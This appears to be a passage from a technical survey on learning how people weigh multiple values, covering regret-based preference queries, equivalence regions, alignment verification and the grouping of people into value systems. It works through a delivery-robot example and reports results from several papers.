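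Their problem is harder than finding a few weights, because the reward for every action in every state is unknown. The algorithm's questions have the form "is this reward at least $b$?", and a person can answer them by choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble. The algorithm chooses the reward for each question using the current minimax-regret policy and the policy that could outperform it by the most. It picks a reward that is still very uncertain and that one of these two policies collects often.

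In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then it had removed only about a third of the uncertainty about the rewards. A method that always asked about the most uncertain reward removed 84% of the uncertainty, but its worst-case loss fell more slowly. Regan and Boutilier also simulated two computer servers that share resources, a task with 900 combinations of state and action. The worst-case loss was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the combinations. These results assume error-free answers.

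### Distance between weights as a measure of error

Two errors in the delivery example show why the distance between the true and learned weights can mislead.

| True weight on speed | Learned weight | Distance | Robot follows | Best policy | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 | B | B | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | B | A | 0.25 |

The larger error doesn't lower the robot's score because it stays inside B's region, but the smaller one crosses the switching point at 5/7, so the robot scores 7.25 instead of the 7.5 it would score with A.

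Many researchers measure the angle between the two weight vectors instead, which has the same fault. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, rescale this angle to an error between 0 and 1. On this scale, the harmless error in the table is 0.057 and the harmful one is 0.002. They prefer to measure how much the cost of the learned path exceeds that of the user's best path, with both costs calculated from the user's true weights. In a simulation of a car driving near another vehicle, they drew 3,000 random weight vectors. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors clustered around a few values, even though the car could steer continuously.

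Wilde and colleagues express the extra cost as a fraction of the best cost, which suits costs with a natural zero, such as travel time. Alignment scores often have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every speed and safety figure would leave the loss in the table's second row at 0.25, but that loss would fall from 3.3% to 0.2% of the best score. A difference in scores avoids this problem, although it still depends on the unit.

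### Choosing the next question

With $w$ between 1/3 and 4/7, the answers to five of the 15 possible comparisons are still uncertain: A or F, D or E, B or C, A or D, and A or E. A common approach is to ask the question that should reveal the most about the weights. If the remaining weights are equally likely and the customer makes no errors, this is the question that divides the range most evenly. "A or D?" divides it 59 to 41 and "B or C?" divides it 60 to 40, so "A or D?" is slightly better by this measure. But if the customer prefers D to A, both B and C remain candidates, and the robot has to ask another question.

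*Equivalence regions.* Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, keep a probability for each region instead of each weight vector. They assume the user answers correctly with probability $p$ above 1/2. After an answer, the algorithm multiplies a region's probability by $p$ if all the weights in the region are consistent with the answer, by $1-p$ if none are, and by 1/2 if only some are. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For the delivery robot, with $p=0.9$ and four equally likely regions at the start, the probabilities change as follows.

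| After the answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| B over D | 37.5% | 37.5% | 21% | 4% |
| C over A | 8% | 42% | 42% | 8% |
| B over C | 15% | 75% | 8% | 2% |

No region's probability drops to zero, so later answers can correct a mistake. The last answer also makes A more likely, because customers who want A also prefer B to C. "B or A?" is then a natural next question, and the answer "B" would raise B's probability to 87%.

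The algorithm shows the user the current path and the alternative that should remove the most probability from the regions. Wilde and colleagues prove that it converges on the correct region if the user answers correctly more than half the time. They also prove that counting all the distinct optimal paths on a map is computationally intractable in general, so in practice the algorithm samples weights and works with only the regions it finds this way.

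Tests of the algorithm used the layout of a real factory. People drew three sets of traffic rules, with 26, 41 and 52 constraints, and a program simulated the user's answers. After 30 questions, the algorithm had identified the right region in 70% of 180 trials, compared with 40% for volume removal, a method that aims to discard as many weights as possible. A single region may contain a huge volume of weights, so a question can discard many of them without bringing the robot closer to a decision. When the simulated user answered 20% of the questions wrongly, the success rates fell to 42% for the algorithm and 20% for volume removal. Giving the algorithm an estimate of the user's accuracy that was off by 0.1 made little difference.

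*Maximum regret.* Counting regions treats every difference between policies as equally serious. The 2020 method of Wilde and colleagues instead looks for the two likely weight vectors with the largest combined loss when each one's best path is scored under the other's weights, and shows the user those two paths. For a delivery robot with no information yet about the user's weights, and with losses measured as differences in score, the first question would be "A or D?", because D loses 10 units if only speed counts and A loses 9 if only safety counts. Once $w$ is known to lie between 1/3 and 4/7, the question becomes "B or C?".

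Wilde and colleagues compared the regret method with one that chooses questions to maximise information about the weights, using simulated users and ten questions per trial. In a driving task with four features, the information method learned the weights more accurately, but both methods produced equally good driving. With more features, the information method made little progress after the sixth question, while the regret method had nearly converged by the eighth. The largest gap was in a task with 19 features, in which a robot crosses a floor with 18 marked areas. The regret method found the best path in nearly every trial after five questions, even though it estimated the weights as badly as the information method did. After eight questions, the information method's paths were still about 15% worse than the best path on average.

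Regret questions were also easier to answer, because they compare paths with very different costs. In the four-feature driving task, simulated users chose the better path 94% of the time with regret questions and 84% of the time with the information method. However, the regret method needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights, and many robots lack a fast one.

*Any measure of behaviour.* Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, remove that requirement. The designer supplies a function $f(\mathbf w,\mathbf w')$ that says how similarly two weight vectors behave. For each possible question $Q$, the algorithm considers each answer $q$, imagines updating its beliefs, and calculates how similar two randomly drawn weight vectors would then be on average. It asks the question with the highest expected similarity:

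$$\max_Q\ \sum_{q}\frac{\mathbb E_{\mathbf w,\mathbf w'}\big[P(q\mid Q,\mathbf w)\,P(q\mid Q,\mathbf w')\,f(\mathbf w,\mathbf w')\big]}{\mathbb E_{\mathbf w''}\big[P(q\mid Q,\mathbf w'')\big]}.$$

All the averages use the current beliefs, so the algorithm draws one sample of weight vectors and uses it to evaluate every candidate question.

For the delivery robot, let $f$ be the negative of the loss from acting on $\mathbf w$ when the true weights are $\mathbf w'$. If all weights between 1/3 and 4/7 are equally likely, the expected loss is 0.20. Asking "A or D?" would reduce it to 0.06, and asking "B or C?" would reduce it to zero, so the algorithm asks about B and C.

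Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of $f$. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and the second whether they spread probability similarly over a set of trajectories. The third, EPIC distance, ignores certain differences between rewards that never affect the optimal policy. They show that maximising information about the weights is a special case of their rule. On a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and a language task with real data, their rule outperformed the information method, by up to 85% in learning rewards that carry over to a new setting.

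### Thirty-one people and a factory map

Most of these results come from programs that answer according to a known formula, but the factory study by Wilde and colleagues used 31 people. They drew traffic rules for robots on a map and answered up to 20 questions, each a choice between two routes for the same trip. The algorithm treated every answer as correct, removed at least one equivalence region with each answer, and stopped early if all the remaining weights led to the same routes.

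It started from the strictest reading of the rules, under which robots break a rule only if they have no other way through. Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one route that broke a rule or made less use of a road they had drawn, and participants chose the alternative in 44% of the questions. On average, the robots' trips initially took 1.81 times as long as they would have without rules, and 1.55 times as long after the questions. Participants who had drawn more rules accepted alternatives for more of their trips.

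These results show that people can answer such questions and that many do not foresee the drawbacks of their rules. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm learned the right weights, because a process that starts with the strictest rules and relaxes them will usually shorten trips, and the study had no separate measure of what each person wanted. Participants rated how well they had specified the robots' behaviour between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 at every stage, so they did not report a clear improvement. Almost half of them wanted to change their rules during the questions, which the system did not allow. Redrawing a rule changes the grounding, so earlier answers may no longer apply.

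### Learning weights and behaviour together

All the methods so far assume that the robot can already produce good behaviour to ask about. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) instead has the agent learn its policy and the weights in the same loop. The method first infers a reward function from each of several experts' demonstrations. It then repeats three steps: train the agent on these rewards, combined using the average of the currently plausible weights; ask which of two recent trajectories is better; and update a probability distribution over the weights with the Bradley-Terry model.

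Using the average weights is sensible because scores are linear in the weights, so the best policy for the average also has the highest expected score under the agent's beliefs. If all weights between 1/3 and 4/7 are equally likely, the average is 0.452 and the robot follows B. Unlike minimax regret, using the average gives no guarantee about the worst case.

Peschl and colleagues tested the method in a burning building on a 6 × 6 grid. The agent earned a reward for staying at a fire extinguisher, and demonstrations showed it how to rescue six lost people. A program answered its questions by always choosing the option that saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher to break ties.

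| Method | Questions | People saved (of 6) | Time at the extinguisher (of 75 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| One reward model learned from comparisons | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

The comparison between the two methods overstates the benefit of learning weights, since MORAL also had the extinguisher reward and 50 demonstrations, while the other method had to learn everything from preference comparisons. Even so, the result shows that an agent may need few preference comparisons once it has the individual rewards and only has to learn how to weigh them.

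In a larger test, an agent had to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, with fragile vases in the way. The program that answered the comparisons had a target ratio for the three jobs and preferred whichever trajectory came closer to it. Most of the learned policies came close to the target, even though this preference is not a weighted sum. In another test, the program preferred trajectories in which the agent broke more vases, but the agent broke fewer and fewer. The agent could only combine rewards learned from two experts who both avoided vases, and no non-negative weights on those rewards favour breaking them. This restriction protects against malicious answers only if every expert behaves safely, and it would also prevent a customer from correcting a fault that all the experts share.

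MORAL chooses its questions by volume removal, so they target the weights instead of the behaviour, but they still worked better than random questions. With random questions, the learned policies were further from the target after 50 questions than after 25. Accuracy fell sharply when the program answered 10% of the questions at random, but even at 30%, MORAL's questions did slightly better than random questions answered without noise.

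The algorithm in Zeng's master's thesis, *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), does not use weights. In each round, the user picks a favourite from the policies found so far, and the algorithm searches only for policies that improve on it. With simulated users, this was faster than computing the whole front when the user strongly favoured one objective. Zeng warns that the search can get stuck. Suppose the algorithm has found only policies D and F for the delivery robot, and a customer with a weight of 0.9 on speed picks F. If the algorithm then accepts only policies at least as good as F on both values, it can find B, which scores 7.7 for this customer, but never A, which scores 9.

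### Which values still matter

The surviving policies also show which values a designer needs to ask about. Suppose the robot has a third value, quietness, on which A scores 1, D scores 9 and the other four policies score 6. At first, the weight on quietness can change which policy is best. B is best with equal weights on speed and safety and none on quietness, but D is best with weights of 0.1 on speed, 0.1 on safety and 0.8 on quietness.

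Now the customer again prefers B to D and C to A. This rules out A and D whatever the three weights are, so only B and C remain, as before. B is 4 units faster than C, 3 units less safe and equally quiet, so the robot chooses B if 4 times the weight on speed exceeds 3 times the weight on safety. The weight on quietness does not affect this choice. Raising it and shrinking the other two in proportion will not change what the robot chooses, as long as the new weights fit the customer's answers.

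In general, a change $\mathbf u$ in the weights leaves every surviving choice intact if

$$\mathbf u\cdot\big(\mathbf v(\pi)-\mathbf v(\pi')\big)=0\quad\text{for every pair of surviving policies }\pi,\pi',$$

and the new weights still fit the answers. In the example, one such change takes 3 parts from speed and 4 parts from safety and gives all 7 to quietness. With $k$ survivors, at most $k-1$ independent directions fail this test. An agent with ten values and three surviving policies therefore has at most two trade-offs left to learn.

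A simpler method is to check one value at a time. If all the survivors score the same on a value, its weight doesn't affect the remaining choice. But this check can miss other irrelevant directions in weight space, such as shifting weight between two values that always rise and fall together by the same amount.

A value can also affect the choice too little to be worth asking about. If C scored 6.2 on quietness instead of 6, ignoring quietness would lose at most 0.2 units. A value may be irrelevant to the choice but still very important to the customer. Someone who cares most about quiet has no reason to discuss it when B and C are equally quiet.

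### Mistakes and close calls

If customers can make mistakes, no answer rules out any weight for certain, so the worst-case loss is no longer a useful stopping rule. B's worst loss over all weights from 0 to 1 is 4 units, at $w=0$, and it stays at 4 however many answers favour B. But if the designer treats each answer as certain, one mistake can make the guarantee false. The designer can instead stop when the expected loss is small, or when a loss above the tolerance is improbable.

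Under the Bradley-Terry model, the harder it is to tell which of two options a customer prefers, the less the customer loses if the robot picks the wrong one. Suppose the robot asks "B or C?" repeatedly and goes with the majority. A customer with a weight of 0.55 scores B 0.85 units higher than C, and 15 answers give the right majority 95% of the time. At a weight of 0.45, B's lead is only 0.15 units, and the same reliability takes about 480 answers, more than most customers would give to avoid a possible loss of 0.15 units.

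A learner can infer from a nearly even split of answers that two paths are close only if it knows how careful the customer is. Wilde and colleagues' region method assumes the same error rate however close the paths are. This makes it less sensitive to a wrong model of the errors, but also prevents it from learning from how often a customer switches between the same two options.

### Testing an agent that is already trained

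When a company buys a robot that someone else trained, the company's weights may be known but not the robot's. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that shows whether such a robot shares a person's values. They call a policy $\epsilon$-value aligned if, from any starting state, it falls short of the best policy by at most $\epsilon$ under the person's rewards.

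For a customer with a weight of 0.5, the tester needs to ask the robot only two questions, "B or C?" and "B or A?". A robot that maximises a weighted sum and answers B both times has a weight between 3/7 and 5/7, so it will follow B. The tester never learns the robot's exact weight, and the same two questions work for every robot of this kind. Brown and colleagues contrast such tests, which need a constant number of questions, with reward learning, where the number grows with the logarithm of the precision required.

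They also deal with ties. A robot with a weight of exactly 3/7 might follow C, although B is also among its best policies. A robot counts as aligned only if every policy that is optimal for it is also optimal for the person. A robot that gives no weight to anything fails this test, because every policy is optimal for it.

The theorem assumes that the robot uses the same features as the tester and behaves optimally for some weighted sum of them. In the delivery example, a robot that instead uses the Chebyshev rule, with a weight of 0.44 on speed, passes the test because it prefers B to both C and A. But if it can choose any of the six policies, it follows E, which leaves the customer 1 unit worse off. Asking the robot about E as well would reveal the problem.

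### When the environment will change

Everything above depends on the policies available now. The customer's answers "B over D", "C over A" and "B over C" show only that $w$ is between 3/7 and 4/7. If roadworks close B, the delivery robot can safely switch to C, because the customer has already said that C is better than A. If the roadworks close C as well, E is best when $w$ is below 6/11 and A is best when it is above. The answer to "A or E?", which made no difference before, now decides the policy. Until the customer answers that question, the robot should follow E, whose worst-case loss is 0.29, compared with 1.29 for A.

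Wilde and colleagues tested how well errors in one situation predict errors in another. They simulated 40 users, generated 200 estimates of each user's weights, and compared the driving scenario with five others in which the second car started elsewhere. The extra cost of the learned path in the original scenario had a correlation of 0.92 with the extra cost in the new ones, while the angle between the estimated and true weights had a correlation of 0.28 with it. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. On the floor with 18 marked areas, neither measure was predictive, because the weight on an area matters only to trips that pass near it.

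A designer who knows where the robot will work can therefore include those places in the questions. The similarity function of Ellis and colleagues can use trajectories from the new setting even if people answer questions about the old one, as when they judge a simulation but the robot will work in a real home. For verification, Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can design the test environments needs only two of them to check a robot's alignment across an infinite family of environments.

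If nobody can foresee the changes, the distance between weights becomes useful again, because it limits the loss everywhere. Let $\hat{\mathbf w}$ be the learned weights, $\hat{\mathbf v}$ the outcome of the best policy for them, and $\mathbf v^*$ the outcome of the best policy for the true weights $\mathbf w$. Under the learned weights, $\hat{\mathbf v}$ scores at least as high as $\mathbf v^*$, so

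$$\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf v^*-\hat{\mathbf v})\ \le\ (\mathbf w-\hat{\mathbf w})\cdot(\mathbf v^*-\hat{\mathbf v}).$$

In any environment where speed stays between 0 and 10 and safety between 0 and 9, the right-hand side is at most 19 times the error in $w$. An error of 0.05 can therefore cause a loss of at most 0.95, and an error of 0.25 can cause a loss of at most 4.75, although an error of 0.25 caused no loss when the robot mistook 0.45 for 0.70.

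This protection takes many answers: almost 900 comparisons of B with C to bring the standard error down to 0.01 for a customer with a weight of 0.5. Nearly all of those answers would be wasted on a robot that will keep its six policies. If the robot will move to unknown streets, asking a few questions now and a few more whenever the surviving policies change may require fewer answers.

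## Learning one weight vector per group in a society

Suppose a delivery robot serves a whole town, where one customer puts a weight of 0.1 on speed and another puts 0.9. If the robot averages the two weights, it gets 0.5 and follows policy B. The first customer then loses 2.8 units compared with D, and the second loses 1.3 units compared with A. Learning separate weights for each customer would avoid these losses, but every customer would have to answer enough questions to determine their own weights.

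Learning one weight vector per group is a compromise between learning one for the whole society and one for each person. If people with similar priorities share a weight vector, an algorithm can pool their answers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a society by a grounding that everyone shares, a short list of weight vectors, and an assignment of each person to one of them. In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended this model to sequential decisions, so that each group also gets a policy.

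### How to score a grouping

Both papers use three measures, all based on discordance, the share of comparisons that two rankings order differently.

- **Coherence** measures the grounding. For each value, it is 1 minus the average discordance between the learned scores and each person's own answers about that value.
- **Representativeness** measures how well the groups fit their members. It is 1 minus the average discordance between each person's overall preferences and those of their group.
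- **Conciseness** measures how different the groups are. It is the discordance between the two most similar groups.

Take three customers of the delivery robot, with weights on speed of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70, who have compared all 15 pairs of policies.

| Group weights | Representativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.89 | – |
| 0.45 and 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

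With two groups, the customer at 0.50 is grouped with the customer at 0.45, because they disagree only about A and D. A third group would represent the customer at 0.50 perfectly, but it would hardly differ from the first group.

The algorithms give priority to coherence and then look for a balance between the other two measures. The 2025 version maximises conciseness divided by (1 − representativeness). The 2026 version minimises

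$$\frac{1-\text{representativeness}}{1+\text{conciseness}}.$$

The denominator is always between 1 and 2, so conciseness can at most halve this score. Any grouping that represents everyone perfectly scores 0, the best possible result, even if each person is in a separate group. In the table, three groups therefore score better than two.

Representativeness is an average over people, so it can be high even when a minority is badly served. If 95 of 100 customers agree with their group on everything and the other five disagree with it on everything, representativeness is still 0.95. Coherence checks only the order of the trajectories, not the gaps between them. The algorithms learn the grounding and the weights together, so people's overall choices can help correct errors in the gaps.

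### Swiss rail travellers

The 2025 paper tested the idea on real choices from a Swiss survey, in which 388 people each chose nine times between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). Each choice was a one-off decision, so there was no policy to learn.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that travellers cared about time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The survey had no question about which route served each value better, so the researchers supplied those answers. They counted the faster route as more time-efficient, the cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and a route with fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable. In the 28% of choices where a route was better on only one of the two comfort features, they used the algorithm to determine which route was more comfortable.

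The algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the weight vector that best matches their choices and adjusting the weights and the grounding to fit the people assigned to them. Suppose the delivery robot has two candidate weights, 0.3 and 0.8, and a customer prefers B to C, B to A, C to A and E to A. The first candidate gets only "B over C" wrong, while the second gets the other three wrong, so the customer joins the first group. If nobody else is in that group, refitting raises its weight above 0.3, because the error on "B over C" raises the weight more than the three correct predictions lower it.

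This process can settle on a poor grouping. The algorithm therefore keeps several candidate solutions and sometimes alters one at random, by adding or removing a group, moving people between groups, or changing the weights. It then refines the altered solution and keeps it if it compares well with the others.

With a single group, the model matched 80.7% of choices, and almost all the weight was on comfort. With three groups, it matched 84.5%. The table shows averages over ten runs.

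| Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The improvement is about one more correct choice for every three travellers. Some of this improvement may not be real. If the same nine choices are used both to assign a traveller to a group and to measure the fit, adding groups will improve the fit even among identical travellers who sometimes make mistakes.

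Better evidence for the groups comes from facts about the travellers that were not in the algorithm's input. In the group that put time first, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. In the group that put cost first, 16% were going shopping, compared with 8% overall, and average income was 9% lower.

The large weight on comfort is harder to interpret. The researchers suspect the algorithm exploited the 28% of cases in which it could define comfort freely. The network that scores comfort also receives the time and cost of each route, so it could count a cheap or fast route as "comfortable" whenever this helped predict choices. Coherence was 1.000 in every run, but this shows only that the networks reproduced the researchers' rules, not that travellers would have agreed with those rules.

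The algorithm also failed to determine how many groups there were. It used every group it was allowed, whether the researchers set the limit at 2, 12, or several numbers in between. They attribute this to the assignment step, which moves each person to the best-fitting group without considering conciseness. The formal score was highest with two groups, but these matched only 81.5% of choices, so the researchers judged three groups to be a better description.

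A group may also reflect the occasion rather than the kind of person. Each traveller's nine choices concerned trips with the same purpose, so the data can't show whether business travellers would still put time first on holiday. The extended abstract *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) proposes a model in which a person's value system depends on the context.

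### Adding a policy for each group

The 2026 algorithm, SVSL-P, collects new comparisons while the agent learns to act, because the first comparisons may not cover the situations the agent will reach.

1. *Make a first guess.* The algorithm fits the rewards, weights and groups to a fixed set of comparisons, using a version of the 2025 method. It stops when representativeness, and coherence on every value, reach 0.85.
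2. *Act.* A single policy network takes the state and a weight vector as input. At each step, the algorithm picks one of its current weight vectors at random, takes the action the network recommends for it or occasionally a random one, and stores the result.
3. *Ask.* Every few hundred steps, it shows pairs of recent trajectories to a random selection of people. They say which trajectory they prefer overall and which serves each value better.
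4. *Assign.* It moves each person to the weight vector that best predicts their overall preferences, and merges groups whose weights are almost the same.
5. *Refit.* It adjusts the reward networks, one per value, and the weights of each group. It uses the Bradley-Terry model for both kinds of answer.
6. *Improve the policy.* It recalculates the rewards of stored experience and trains the policy network on them with Envelope Q-learning.

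Steps 2 and 6 run continually, and steps 3 to 5 run whenever new answers are due. At the end, entering a group's weights into the policy network gives that group's policy.

In the refitting step, the loss prioritizes coherence by giving the prediction error on each value an adjustable multiplier. If coherence on a value falls below the best level found so far, the algorithm raises that value's multiplier. Another term lowers the loss when groups make different predictions, which discourages redundant groups.

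SVSL-P asks people only for their own preferences, whereas Pb-MORL, the method of Mu and colleagues, requires a teacher to answer under weights that the algorithm supplies. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider this difference crucial for real applications, and SVSL-P's questions are certainly easier to understand.

There are still far too many questions for people to answer. In the Firefighters test, the algorithm showed 300 pairs to each of 11 agents every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That is about 1.3 million pairs, or 88,000 for each of the 15 simulated agents, with three questions about every pair. The researchers list reducing the number of questions as future work.

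### Simulated firefighters and car drivers

The researchers tested SVSL-P in simulation, on the smaller version of Firefighters and on Multivalued Car, which is based on the driving task of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues.

The agents were created by training a policy network on the true rewards and selecting one weight vector for each point the network found on the front, which gave 5 vectors in Firefighters and 14 in Multivalued Car. Three agents shared each vector in Firefighters and two in Multivalued Car, for totals of 15 and 28 agents. Of each agent's initial trajectories, 80% came from its own best policy with occasional random actions, and the rest came from a policy that acted at random.

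The researchers compared SVSL-P with Pb-MORL and SVSL. SVSL learns the groups and rewards from the fixed comparisons alone, then trains a policy. Pb-MORL doesn't form groups, so they gave it as many evenly spaced weight vectors as there were agents, assigned each agent to the best-fitting vector and dropped the vectors with no agents. The table shows averages over ten runs with different random seeds. The last column gives the maximum utility loss when only the groups' policies are available.

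| Simulation | Method | Groups found | Representativeness | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | SVSL | 2 | 0.915 | 46.653 |
| Firefighters | Pb-MORL | 2–4 | 0.922 | 1.240 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 4–5 | 0.968 | 0.174 |
| Multivalued Car | SVSL | 1–5 | 0.771 | 18.562 |
| Multivalued Car | Pb-MORL | 5–9 | 0.890 | 1.784 |
| Multivalued Car | SVSL-P | 4–6 | 0.908 | 1.522 |

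In Firefighters, SVSL and Pb-MORL predicted people's preferences in the data almost equally well, but the rewards SVSL learned led to very poor policies. The best policies score between about 5 and 7.5, so SVSL's loss of 46.7 means a score of around −40, close to the lowest possible total of −50 for a 50-step episode.

All three methods have high representativeness in Firefighters, which also suggests that any weights would have predicted many of the answers, as with B against F. The few comparisons on which people disagree determine how they should be grouped.

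SVSL-P's advantage over SVSL could come from online feedback covering the behaviour the agent was learning, from the larger number of comparisons, or from both. SVSL trained on only 100 overall comparisons per agent, plus 100 for each value, while SVSL-P could collect far more. Giving SVSL the same number of comparisons would separate the two effects.

SVSL-P has a clear advantage over Pb-MORL in Firefighters. Its coherence was 0.967 on professionalism and 0.951 on proximity, compared with 0.863 and 0.920 for Pb-MORL, and its utility loss was lower by far more than the variation between runs. In Multivalued Car, the two methods' utility losses differed by only 0.26, while each had a standard deviation of about 0.65 between runs, so ten runs are too few to tell the losses apart. When the researchers measured the fronts from all the candidate weights, instead of only the final groups' weights,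 Pb-MORL did slightly better.

In Multivalued Car, SVSL-P matched people's preferences a little better than Pb-MORL while using fewer groups. But with four to six groups, the 14 kinds of driver could not each get their own best policy, so some got a compromise.

On average, only 47.1% of the group weights that SVSL-P found in Firefighters led to a policy on the true front, compared with 40.8% for Pb-MORL. Most of the other policies' shortfalls must have been small, since the average worst-case loss of 0.174 is about 3% of a good policy's score. A group's policy can therefore be nearly optimal for its members even though another policy dominates it.

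### Two groups with one policy

In some runs, SVSL-P found two groups with different preferences but the same policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that, especially in Firefighters, different weights produce very similar or identical comparisons between the available trajectories. The algorithm tries to reduce errors in those comparisons, so its objective may barely distinguish one set of groups from another. They use this to explain why the number of groups varied between runs. It also helps to explain the shared policies, because the objective doesn't compare what the groups' policies do.

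Groups with different weights are likely to share a best policy, since there are usually fewer best policies than rankings of the policies. An algorithm that groups people by their preferences correctly separates customers with weights of 0.45 and 0.70, even though a policy network correctly gives both groups policy B.

In the simulations, however, a shared policy is more likely a sign of error. The researchers chose the agents to cover distinct points on the front, so agents with different weights always had different best policies. If two groups end up with the same policy, either the algorithm has separated agents with identical weights or some agents have a policy that isn't their best.

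The simulations therefore never tested a society that includes people like the customers at 0.45 and 0.70. They also had the same number of agents at every point on the front. In a real town, most customers might want B for different reasons, and only a few might want D. An algorithm that did well with evenly spread agents could overlook the few who want D, or split the customers who want B into several groups.

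### Merging by weights or by policy

SVSL-P merges two groups when their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, and it moves everyone to the larger group. In the delivery example, merging groups that have the same best policy instead would lead to the opposite decision in two cases.

| Weights on speed | Best policies | Merge by weights? | Merge by policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.73 | B and A | Yes | No |
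| 0.45 and 0.70 | B and B | No | Yes |

The first merger does little harm. If the group at 0.70 is larger, customers at 0.73 get B, which scores 7.19 for them, instead of A, which scores 7.30. With these six policies, no merger of two groups under the rule can lower anyone's score by more than 0.35 units, because the gap between neighbouring policies' scores grows by at most 7 units per unit of weight. But any loss always falls on the smaller group.

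The effect of the 0.05 threshold also depends on the units. If the designer made every speed figure ten times as large, weights of 0.45 and 0.55 would become about 0.08 and 0.11 for the same customers, and the rule would merge two groups that it had kept separate.

Merging by policy has the advantage of grouping people by the behaviour they want from the robot. A town working out how many kinds of service it must offer can count the customers at 0.45 and 0.70 together, since both want B. Fewer groups are easier to explain and check, and this merger leaves nobody with a worse policy as long as the robot's options stay the same. Merging by policy also avoids the problem with units, because the best policy stays the same when the units change and the weights are adjusted to match.

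But a merged group with a single weight vector would describe its members less accurately. If the two groups are the same size, any shared weight between 0.45 and 0.70 lowers their representativeness from 1 to 0.83, because it can match only one group's preference in each of the five comparisons on which they disagree. If the shared weight is 0.55 and roadworks then close B, the robot switches to C, which scores 5.2 for the customers whose own weight is 0.70, although A would score 7.

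Merging groups that share a policy is also risky during training. Fewer than half of the group policies in Firefighters were exactly on the front, so two groups may share a policy only because the network hasn't yet learned the right one for either. A small improvement in the network could separate their policies again, but merging the groups would remove one of the weight vectors that could have revealed the mistake.

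Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm should merge groups that have different preferences but the same or similar policies. One solution is to keep the weight vectors separate and merge only the policies in use. The robot would follow B for both groups but keep a record that they disagree about A and C. SVSL-P needs almost no extra parameters for this, because all the groups already share one network and an extra group adds only one weight per value. The drawback is that each group's weights still have to be learned from fewer people.

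If the number of groups must be small, the designer can compare utility losses instead. Two groups could merge if neither would lose more than, for example, 0.2 units by following the other's policy. This rule would allow both mergers in the table. To protect customers from future changes, the designer could also require the loss to stay small if B closes, which would keep 0.45 and 0.70 separate.

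### Experts with different weights and shared prohibitions

An algorithm can also infer groups from demonstrations. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, consider experts who share features and forbidden states but weigh the features differently. Drivers, for example, obey the same lane boundaries even if some want the shortest route and others the most scenic. The demonstrations given to their algorithm, MOCI, are not labeled by the kind of expert who produced them.

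SVSL-P puts each person in exactly one group, but MOCI calculates the probability that each demonstration came from each type of expert. If $p_k$ is the share of type $k$, with weights $\mathbf w_k$, and $C$ is the set of forbidden states, the probability that demonstration $\tau_i$ came from type $k$ is

$$r_{ik}=\frac{p_k\,P(\tau_i\mid \mathbf w_k,C)}{\sum_j p_j\,P(\tau_i\mid \mathbf w_j,C)}.$$

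MOCI relies on the maximum entropy model, in which experts act partly at random. Suppose half of the delivery robots have a speed weight of 0.45, the other half have 0.70, and both kinds choose among the six policies in this way. If an observer sees a robot follow C, the probability that its weight is 0.45 is 82%. The probability is 12% if the robot follows A and 45% if it follows B. B is the best policy under both weights, so observing it gives little evidence about which weight the robot has.

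MOCI then updates each type's weights, counting each demonstration in proportion to these probabilities. It also looks for forbidden states among those that no expert visited. If experts would probably have passed through a state had it been allowed, forbidding it makes their actual behaviour more likely under the model. MOCI forbids the state that raises this likelihood most, and repeats this until the gain is too small. These prohibitions apply whatever the weights are, so they can represent duties that a weighted sum would trade off against other values.

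Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on a small grid with ten demonstrations from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. The algorithm learned which terrain each expert liked and which they avoided, and it correctly marked the water as forbidden. But it also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that neither expert had visited. More demonstrations reduced these errors.

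On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's error in identifying forbidden states was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume all experts are alike. Little of this improvement seems to come from modelling two types of expert. In a separate test with 50 random datasets, MOCI's error was 0.023 when it assumed two types and 0.027 when it assumed one.

Adding a second type also barely improved the model's fit to the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration rose from −203.732 to −203.699, which Shah and colleagues call statistically significant. If each dataset contained 20 demonstrations, as in the main experiment, the total log-likelihood rose by about 0.7. The Akaike information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, favors the larger model only if the total rises by more than 1 for each extra parameter, and a second type adds several parameters. By that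 rule, an analyst who didn't already know there were two types would have chosen a model with only one.

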